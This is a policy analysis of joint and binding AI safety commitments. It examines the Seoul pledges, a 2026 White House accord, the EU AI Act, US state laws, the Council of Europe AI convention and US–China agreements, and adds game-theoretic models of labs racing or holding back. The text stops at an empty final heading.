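# Binding joint safety commitments among AI developers and states

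## What makes a safety commitment joint, binding and credible

A joint safety commitment is a promise that several AI developers, or several governments, make to one another about how they will build and test their most capable systems. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. Each has a host state, whose courts and regulators have authority over it. Plans for a worldwide treaty also include the many countries without frontier developers, because an accident or attack that begins elsewhere can still harm them and the supply chain for training hardware runs through many countries. PauseAI, a campaign group, would start with the United States and China and then bring in the European Union.

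Proposals differ on what the parties would promise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed those made since 2023 and found that most start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders may be able to count the chips, which are physical objects made by a concentrated industry. Laws and proposals set different thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while the Biden administration's executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10^26. Most treaty drafters want a lower threshold, between 10^21 and 10^25, so the strictest treaty proposals would start at one ten-thousandth of the loosest. Any threshold would need regular revision, because better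 algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

A developer whose model is above the line might have to test it for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or deceiving people, and let outside auditors examine both the model and the company's risk procedures. It might have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model and strip out its safeguards. It might also have to report serious incidents, and to stop training if the test results are bad enough. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to evaluate models, the power to order a pause.

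Testing is the weak point of these commitments. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score, and the UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A company could fully keep a promise to test before release and still leave everyone unsure which test result should have stopped the release.

### Why share obligations at all

One argument for governments to go beyond regulating their own companies is that the harm can cross borders. If a developer releases a dangerous model, or has one stolen, the developer has already profited and everybody else shares the damage. Another argument is that a laboratory that spends six months on extra tests gives a six-month lead to any competitor that skips them. Governments feel the same pressure on behalf of their national industries, and game theorists model it as a race. Scholefield and colleagues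 report both arguments and add that checking compliance will probably require cooperation between countries anyway, given where the hardware comes from.

However, a pause delays useful systems along with dangerous ones, and people who would have gained from a better medicine or a cheaper service lose those benefits in the meantime. How much they lose depends heavily on where the limit is set, since a limit at 10^21 operations covers far more work than one at 10^25.

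A commitment can also cost a party its position relative to others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that when someone commits to an inflexible cooperative course, others can adapt to it and exploit them. This is a strong objection to a promise made alone, but a weaker one to a shared promise, which is meant to stop the others from running ahead. If some signatories cheat, the objection applies fully again.

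The rules can also serve purposes other than safety. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warn that groups can use their cooperative skills to exclude outsiders, and that some of the abilities used for cooperation are similar to those used for coercion. For example, leading companies could agree on an expensive audit that protects the public but also keeps out newcomers who can't afford it, or an inspector sent to check safety could bring back trade secrets. Hammond and colleagues add that an actor able to make credible promises can usually make credible threats too.

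These burdens vary widely between obligations. A duty to report incidents only slightly reduces anyone's benefits or position, while a pause reduces them greatly and so needs the strongest case for sharing the burden.

### One pledge, four properties

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, might pledge not to conduct any training run above 10^27 operations until an outside auditor has checked whether the laboratory's latest model can help people make biological weapons. Such a pledge can be joint, legally binding, enforceable and credible, or it can have any one of these properties without the other three.

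A safety commitment is joint if each laboratory owes its duty to the other. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a report for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, defines an agreement as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour, and separates it from commitments that one party makes alone. If Alder and Birch publish identical statements on the same morning, their pledges are separate, and Alder has no claim on Birch when Birch takes its statement down. The pledge becomes joint if they sign one letter in which each makes its promise to the other. It is still joint if the letter disclaims any legal effect, no one would punish a breach, and the whole industry knows both firms have already booked the data centres for a bigger run, but it is then neither binding nor credible.

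A pledge is legally binding if it creates a duty in law. For states, Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, written for the UN's International Law Commission, reasons that a single international obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty. The wording often shows whether an agreement is binding. Hollis lists "shall" and "undertake" as signs of a treaty, and "should" and "intend" as signs of what he calls a political commitment, an agreement with only political or moral force. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Even "shall" is weak evidence by itself, since drafters can soften it to "shall work towards".

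Companies would normally bind themselves by contract under national law, but two laboratories that tried this might run into competition law. In an early 1990s study of environmental treaties, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization noted that firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce, but that many countries outlaw cartels. A deal between rival laboratories to hold back could look like a cartel.

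A commitment can be binding without being joint or credible. If Alder's government writes the compute limit into Alder's operating licence, Alder owes a duty to the government, and Birch is not a party to it. The duty exists even if the licence sets no penalty, the ministry has no inspectors, and everybody in the trade expects Alder to ignore it. Lawyers have long accepted that a duty can exist without a sanction. The standard American definition of a contract, which *Introduction to Contract Law* quotes, covers promises for whose breach the law gives a remedy and also promises whose performance the law "in some way recognizes as a duty".

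A commitment is enforceable, in the sense used here, if somebody, not necessarily a judge, can penalize a breach. Suppose Alder announces the limit on its own website, with no promise to Birch and no legal force, and its largest customer declares that it will cancel its orders if Alder exceeds the limit. Those orders are worth $50 million a year, while the bigger model would bring in $2 billion. The commitment is enforceable, but no rival believes that losing the orders would deter Alder.

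Treaties often have the opposite problem, because they are binding but a country that breaks one may never face a penalty. A country harmed by a breach can take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but as FAO observes, nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses.

Finally, a pledge is credible if others expect the party to keep it. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as something that a party cannot go back on, or can go back on only at a loss, and call it credible when other actors believe that the party will follow through. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change what a party gains or loses by its choice, from "hard" ones, which remove a choice altogether. Suppose Alder's director remarks over dinner that the company won't train anything above the limit this year. She has promised nothing to Birch,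 no law applies and nobody would punish her for going back on her word. But Birch knows that Alder can't exceed the limit until its new chips arrive next spring, so it believes her completely until then. Because credibility depends on what others believe, they can wrongly trust or wrongly doubt a pledge, and better evidence about Alder's chips can suddenly raise or destroy its credibility.

### Accepting an obligation and keeping it

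Defection means breaking a shared restraint, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. Alder defects if it rents a data centre under another name and trains the bigger model there. Leaving after giving any notice the letter requires is not defection, even if Birch dislikes the result.

Where no court or other outside authority can punish defection, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes agreements in which no third party decides whether a violation has happened and the injured side can respond only by ending the agreement. Each party therefore weighs the gain from a violation, G, against the present value of the future benefits it would lose if the other found out, V. If the chance of discovery is p, the agreement holds as long as G is smaller than p × V.

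Whether Alder keeps its word can depend on how likely Birch is to discover cheating and how long Alder expects restraint to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each quarter of mutual restraint is worth 10 to Alder, that Alder values each later quarter 10% less than the one before, and that cheating would bring a single gain of 30. Future quarters are then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. If Birch is certain to find out, Alder keeps its word. If Birch has only a 30% chance of finding out, the expected loss is 27, so Alder cheats. Alder also cheats if discovery is certain but it thinks restraint will matter for only three more quarters, because those are worth about 24. Companies that expect the contest to end soon therefore have little to lose by cheating.

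By the same arithmetic, a pledge with no legal force can still be worth having. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) make this point about employment, where courts could not enforce much of what worker and employer expect from each other, but both sides do it because they want the relationship to continue. More coercion is also not always better. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that outside sanctions can crowd out the parties' own reasons to comply, and explore whether the same happens with treaties.

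Whether the parties will accept an obligation is a different question from whether it will hold, and the two can have very different answers. About 150 countries signed each of the conventions on climate and biological diversity that came out of Rio de Janeiro in 1992. In response, FAO asked whether such treaties achieve real cooperation or merely write down what the signatories would have done anyway. A treaty that only writes this down is easy to sign and keep because it requires no change in behaviour. *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of work by Scott Barrett, an economist who has studied this problem for decades, reports that he counts such a treaty as a failure.

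One of Barrett's examples, which FAO sets out in full, shows how a treaty that requires real cuts can lose most of its members. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each bears the cost of its own cuts, and all ten benefit from every cut. Each country's net benefit is 3,800 with no agreement and 20,000 if all ten cooperate fully. But a country that leaves while the other nine stay in gets 32,600, because it benefits from their cuts and makes hardly any of its own. Countries keep leaving until three members remain. Those three earn 4,600 each and the outsiders earn 6,200 each. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The total for all ten is then 57,200, compared with 38,000 under no agreement and 200,000 under full cooperation.

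The punishment for leaving is weak, because the remaining members only cut emissions a little less, and in a large group that hurts the leaver too little to deter it. Smaller groups can do better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involved just four countries and succeeded. There are only a handful of frontier developers and fewer host states, so on numbers alone AI looks closer to the fur seal case than to climate. But the comparison makes AI cooperation look easier than it is, because a country that leaves Barrett's treaty only free-rides on the others' cuts, while a developer that breaks a compute limit might pull ahead of everyone who kept to it.

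Treaty makers can also change countries' incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members and offered money to poorer members. India had planned to make more of these chemicals and at first refused to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992, when it saw its export market shrinking and had been promised payments. India also joined the Paris climate agreement, not long after announcing plans to double its coal production, but the agreement gave it no compelling reason to reconsider those plans.

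Some proposals for AI follow the Montreal Protocol's method. Scholefield and colleagues describe one in which an international body would certify that states meet its safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would put the most pressure on countries that need to buy AI from abroad, and much less on the United States and China, which have their own developers.

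## How binding the commitments made so far are

By early December 2026, no instrument legally bound rival frontier developers to one another, and none bound the United States and China to each other on AI safety. Companies had signed shared pledges without legal force. Legislatures had passed laws that carry fines, but developers owe their duties under those laws to governments, not to their competitors. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, had drafted a treaty that is joint and legally binding in form, but too few parties had ratified it for it to take effect, and it leaves out much of what frontier developers do.

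These instruments also differ in how firm their verbs are, who checks, what follows a breach and how a party can leave.

### Joint but not binding

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more joined them that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments, and some scored 0% on one of them. A company that scored zero might have kept the commitment without publishing anything about it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The paper concluded that companies should disclose how they meet such commitments in a form that others can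 verify.

Another early promise was easier to check. Around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The following month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The strongest promise in it is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company can't keep the model's risks below certain thresholds.

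Each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose Alder considers a model too dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while Birch does so only once a model can design a new one. A model that can do the first but not the second would stop Alder and not Birch, and both would have kept their word. The companies did agree that their thresholds should take input from their home governments "as appropriate" and should fit any relevant international agreements. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries at the same summit, in Seoul, agreed to develop shared thresholds, which could have given the companies a common standard. But the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, concentrated on AI's promise and opportunities, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the future of the Seoul standards an open question.

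The Seoul text also gives no company a claim against another, so it is closer to sixteen parallel pledges than to one fully joint commitment. Checking compliance depends mostly on what each company publishes about itself, and companies may withhold sensitive commercial information. The text sets no penalty for a breach and no procedure for leaving. A company has little need to leave, because it may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. For example, Alder could raise a threshold the week before its new model would have crossed it, publish an explanation and still comply.

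The companies had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly met every part of the commitment, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Six companies got an F and none did better than a B-. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve companies with published policies. These included ten of the original sixteen, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

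Even a published framework may commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. Those industries have had decades to work out their rules, so low scores were likely. Still, Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements, so the Seoul commitments have given lawmakers something to use.

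### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Super intelligence is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign this accord, and neither did any developer from outside the United States.

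The one-page text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, has four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company also has to ensure that its models don't hack into other systems.
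- An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Outside auditors are an addition, since companies now do much of their own safety testing. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers set no point at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the industry, also noted that the accord contains nothing about slowing development, which some signatories had called for earlier that month.

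Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but it makes each company responsible for its own technology, and each can carry out the four layers alone. The only promise that requires the companies to act together is to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices.

A former official at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, criticised the accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The official argues that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove the resulting statement false. A company that builds none of the layers can still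 truthfully say it believes it should. The official found the word "will" only in the promise to hold regular meetings.

This criticism is fair to the main sentence but a little too harsh on the whole text. Near the end, the signatories add that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not the law ever requires it. That is a promise to act, although in September it set no date.

By law, when CFIUS makes an agreement with a company to reduce a security risk, the agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official applies this test and concludes that the accord leaves others to create those conditions.

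An effective accord would reduce the danger if every company complied, but compliance with this one is hard to judge. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out, in remarks reported by Nautilus, that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. The accord also leaves the companies with the same commercial reasons to advance capabilities.

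Outsiders could verify whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee. The quality of the audit is harder to verify, because the auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company decides that one hour of automated tests is enough to rule out its model helping with biological weapons, and always runs those tests, an auditor could give it a clean report.

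Monitoring the accord would require someone outside each company who could follow its compliance over time, but the auditors and internal teams report to the company's own board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so a reader with all six audit reports might be unable to compare them.

The accord fails on enforcement. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it sets out no consequences for a breach and lets companies define safety on their own terms.

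On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates. According to a Reuters dispatch published by CNA, the White House statement listed SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

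The commitment on the board meeting, where directors would find out whether their company had kept its promises, uses the weakest verb. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. An early start could help if the auditors advise on the standards, but they would later be auditing against rules they had helped write.

These dates and auditors don't make the accord any more legally binding. The deadlines are still voluntary, and nobody gained a right to sue on 3 December. However, they make some breaches much easier to see. In October, a company without an auditor could say it was still choosing one, but from 1 January 2027 a journalist or a rival can ask for the auditor's name.

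In Telser's terms, the dates raise the chance of discovery, p, but do little to raise the loss that follows it, V. Suppose a cheap, superficial audit saves Alder 10, and Alder would lose 4 in goodwill if exposed. If the chance of exposure rises from 30% to 100%, Alder's expected loss rises from 1.2 to 4, which is still less than the 10 it saves, so it still buys the cheap audit. If Alder's largest customers insisted on a serious audit and it stood to lose 20 if exposed, the same dates would raise its expected loss from 6 to 20, and the cheap audit would no longer be worth buying.

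The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive commercial claims. If Alder told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had, the commission might have a case. Its case would be much weaker against a company that had only said what it believed it should do. A company's contract with its auditor will also be enforceable, but only by those two parties, so the other signatories couldn't use it to demand a better audit.

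### Binding but not joint

Developers whose models are available in the European Union already have legal duties under the AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models above its systemic-risk threshold to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

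The EU AI Act binds developers whether or not they agree to it, unlike a pledge, which they can avoid by refusing to sign. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties under the Act. Meta's legal duties stayed the same, and it lost only one convenient way of proving that it complied.

In the United States, the main laws come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Under Illinois's SB 315, as under these two laws, developers would owe their duties to the state and not to other developers.

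| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who can seek or impose a fine | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

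California's law makes a company's own safety promises legally binding. If Alder announces that it will test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can sue. But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken its duties almost as easily as under the Seoul text, provided that its framework still covers the topics the law lists.

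The size of a fine also matters. In the earlier example, Alder stood to earn $2 billion from its bigger model. If its annual turnover is $40 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, so a company that considered only the fine would still go ahead. The EU's power to withdraw the model from its market is the stronger threat, because Alder would lose the European part of the $2 billion. In California, the largest fine for a single violation would be $1 million, a two-thousandth of the gain. A law with fines that small works mainly by making companies publish information and by exposing them to customers, investors and courts if that information proves false.

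None of these laws gives one developer a legal claim against another. This may not matter much within a single jurisdiction. If Alder and Birch both sell in Europe, each knows that the other faces the same tests and fines, which is much of what they would want from a joint commitment. The EU's member states have also bound themselves to one another to some extent, since France alone can't exempt a French developer from the Act.

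These laws apply only within their own jurisdictions, but the lack of a joint duty matters more. A Chinese laboratory that keeps its model out of Europe and the United States has no duties under any of them, and an American developer can avoid the European rules by not offering its model in Europe. Lawmakers can also change their own rules without the agreement of other governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. The delay didn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, but no foreign government had the right to object that a treaty partner would have had.

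The US federal government has avoided comparable duties. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does have testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but it made each one with a single company, so they create no duties between the companies either.

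A federal law could close part of this gap. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI published a blueprint in June for writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, and that two members of Congress, one from each party, had drafted their own bill. The White House accord also leaves room for future legislation. Such a law would give the accord's signatories most of what they could hope to get from one another, because it would put all the American developers under the same duty, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

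### Joint and binding, but narrow

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties would owe one another a legal duty to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did in May 2026.

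The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but isn't a member state, so four more parties have to ratify, at least three of them member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to LexBlog, so if the fifth ratification had arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

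Until it does, the signatories have only a limited legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory can therefore delay new AI rules, but it might breach Article 18 by doing something that made the convention pointless. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on why ratification has stalled. Governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules while the mechanisms for applying those rules are not yet operating.

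The treaty's scope would be narrow even if everyone ratified. A study by the European research project ENSURED (2025), drawing on interviews about the negotiations, found that the sharpest disputes concerned private companies and national security. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the UK, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. The final text follows the American approach. A government must address the risks from other private companies, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures, and it must declare its choice.

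The declarations made so far differ widely. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act and other EU law, so a developer selling in Europe would probably notice little change.

A government doesn't have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", according to the text quoted by SecurityWeek. The United States had argued for covering national security, partly because this would make it harder for countries with poor human rights records, such as China, to join. It gave way because the EU and other states could not change their position. Governments also resisted detailed rules on research and development and preferred to focus on the use of AI, where they thought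 the harm would appear. This leaves a serious gap for frontier systems, because a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before anyone outside the company uses it.

Many of the remaining duties are soft. Governments must "seek to ensure", where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* finds that the text offers more encouragement than precise legal rights. A conference of the parties would interpret the convention and monitor how governments apply it, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

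The companies seem to have expected little from the convention. ENSURED reports that their attendance at the negotiations dropped considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023, and that American companies expected no direct new regulation. There is a case for the compromises, because broad principles can survive changes in technology and the flexible terms brought in signatories that a stricter text would have driven away. But two years after opening for signature, the convention had only one ratification, so the loose terms had produced many more signatures than legal commitments.

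### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States signed the convention, but China did not. China has been building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation rather than to limit AI training.

In September 2026, the two governments reached an agreement more directly related to safety. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it, or what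 each side would have to tell the other.

The Cold War agreements were firmer on both points. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum whose annex specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. In 1971 they added a legal obligation to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company in 2026, it would be unclear from the announced terms whether Washington had to notify Beijing.

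The channel could still be useful, because a government that fears retaliation for an attack it didn't order has a strong reason to use it, whether or not a treaty requires this. That reason is weaker when the incident is embarrassing and the other side may never trace it.

After Trump and Xi met again in China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

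An oral agreement between states can be legally binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But the minister had recorded his words in a minute, so the court knew what he had promised and to whom. For Shenzhen, the public has one American official's account, given in a television interview, of what two presidents said to each other. Without an agreed text, it is very hard to show that either president meant to accept a legal duty, or what that duty was.

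The earlier understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower and better documented. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The understanding was not a treaty, but each government could cite the other's account of it.

The Shenzhen version covers far more decisions, but "involved" is vague. It could describe an officer who studies a proposed target for an hour or one who approves forty targets in a minute because the software recommended them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Even if that happened, both armies could claim to have kept the agreement.

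## Why a party that wants safety may still refuse to hold back

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Yet the White House accord that their companies then signed did not include a slowdown. All four men may still have been sincere, because a company can want a slower pace and refuse to go first. Whether that refusal is reasonable depends on how dangerous the company thinks the technology is and what it expects its rivals to do.

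### Two games with different remedies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race each other. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and to race otherwise. A party in a prisoner's dilemma will race even if it trusts its rival completely, so an agreement has to make racing less attractive, for instance through fines or chips that enforce the limit. In an assurance game, the agreement only has to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back.

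The parties' beliefs about danger determine which game they are in. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each gets 50. If only one races, it wins the prize unless there is a disaster, which has probability p and in which each laboratory loses L. The racer's expected payoff is therefore (1 − p) × 100 − p × L, and the other laboratory's is −p × L. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize. Assume for now that a second racer adds no danger, so each expects (1 − p) × 50 − p × L.

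If Birch holds back, Alder gets 50 by doing the same, which beats racing only if p is greater than 50/(100 + L). When L is 100, that threshold is 25%. If Birch races, Alder does better by racing too, since it faces the same danger either way and might win. So the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 25% and an assurance game when it is above.

| Alder's expected payoff when L = 100 | p = 10% | p = 40% | 40% with one racer, 80% with two |
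|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only Alder races | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 | −70 |
| Only Birch races | −10 | −40 | −40 |

At 10%, Alder gets 30 more by racing than by holding back if Birch holds back, and 45 more if Birch races. Birch reasons the same way, so both race and get 35 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back.

When the danger is 40%, racing alone is worth only 20 to Alder, so it would prefer to hold back if Birch did. But if Alder expects Birch to race, racing too cuts its expected loss from 40 to 10. Both laboratories could therefore race even though each expects to lose by it. The greater the danger, the less confidence Alder needs that Birch will hold back. At 30% it would need to be about 78% sure, at 40% it need only think this more likely than not, and at 50% it would need to be only 33% sure.

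A second racer could easily add danger, because two hurried projects offer two chances for something to go wrong. If the second racer raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%, Alder loses 70 on average by racing against Birch and 40 by holding back. Holding back is then Alder's best choice whatever Birch does. The same is true for any combined risk above 60%, and two projects with independent 40% chances of disaster would have a combined risk of 64%.

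*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large shared catastrophe may not deter a player, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and so cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. In the example above, this is true if Birch is certain to race and a second racer adds no danger, because Alder then loses p × L whatever it does. But Alder creates the danger by racing if Birch would hold back, and increases it if Birch races and two racers are more dangerous than one. The argument works for a laboratory that is convinced the disaster will come whether or not it races. An agreement might change that belief, since it depends on what the laboratory expects the other side to do.

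### When rivals can watch and respond

Real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other repeatedly, and Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that do this continuously. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of a firm's top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

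The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this as h, the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for a racing firm as the changing rate it actually faces:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level can't keep up a slower pace, because each gains by racing.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, a race and a joint slowdown can both last. Neither firm wants to change course alone.
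- If h is above (1 − g)α, a joint slowdown can last but an all-out race cannot. The leader gains from a brief pause even if its rival never stops.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half of top speed, the dividing lines for h are 0.5 and 1. One example sets h at 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. If the leader slows down and its rival catches up but keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. Two level firms that both slowed down would earn 0.4. The possible loss is under 2% and the possible gain is much larger, but a leader that is sure its rival will race has no reason to accept even the small loss.

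In this model, a moderately dangerous technology is harder to restrain than an extremely dangerous one. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less speed. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the dividing lines would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. If firms can hide new models before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, cheating becomes worthwhile if the firm can hide its models for long enough.

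The model probably overstates firms' recklessness a little, because in it a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

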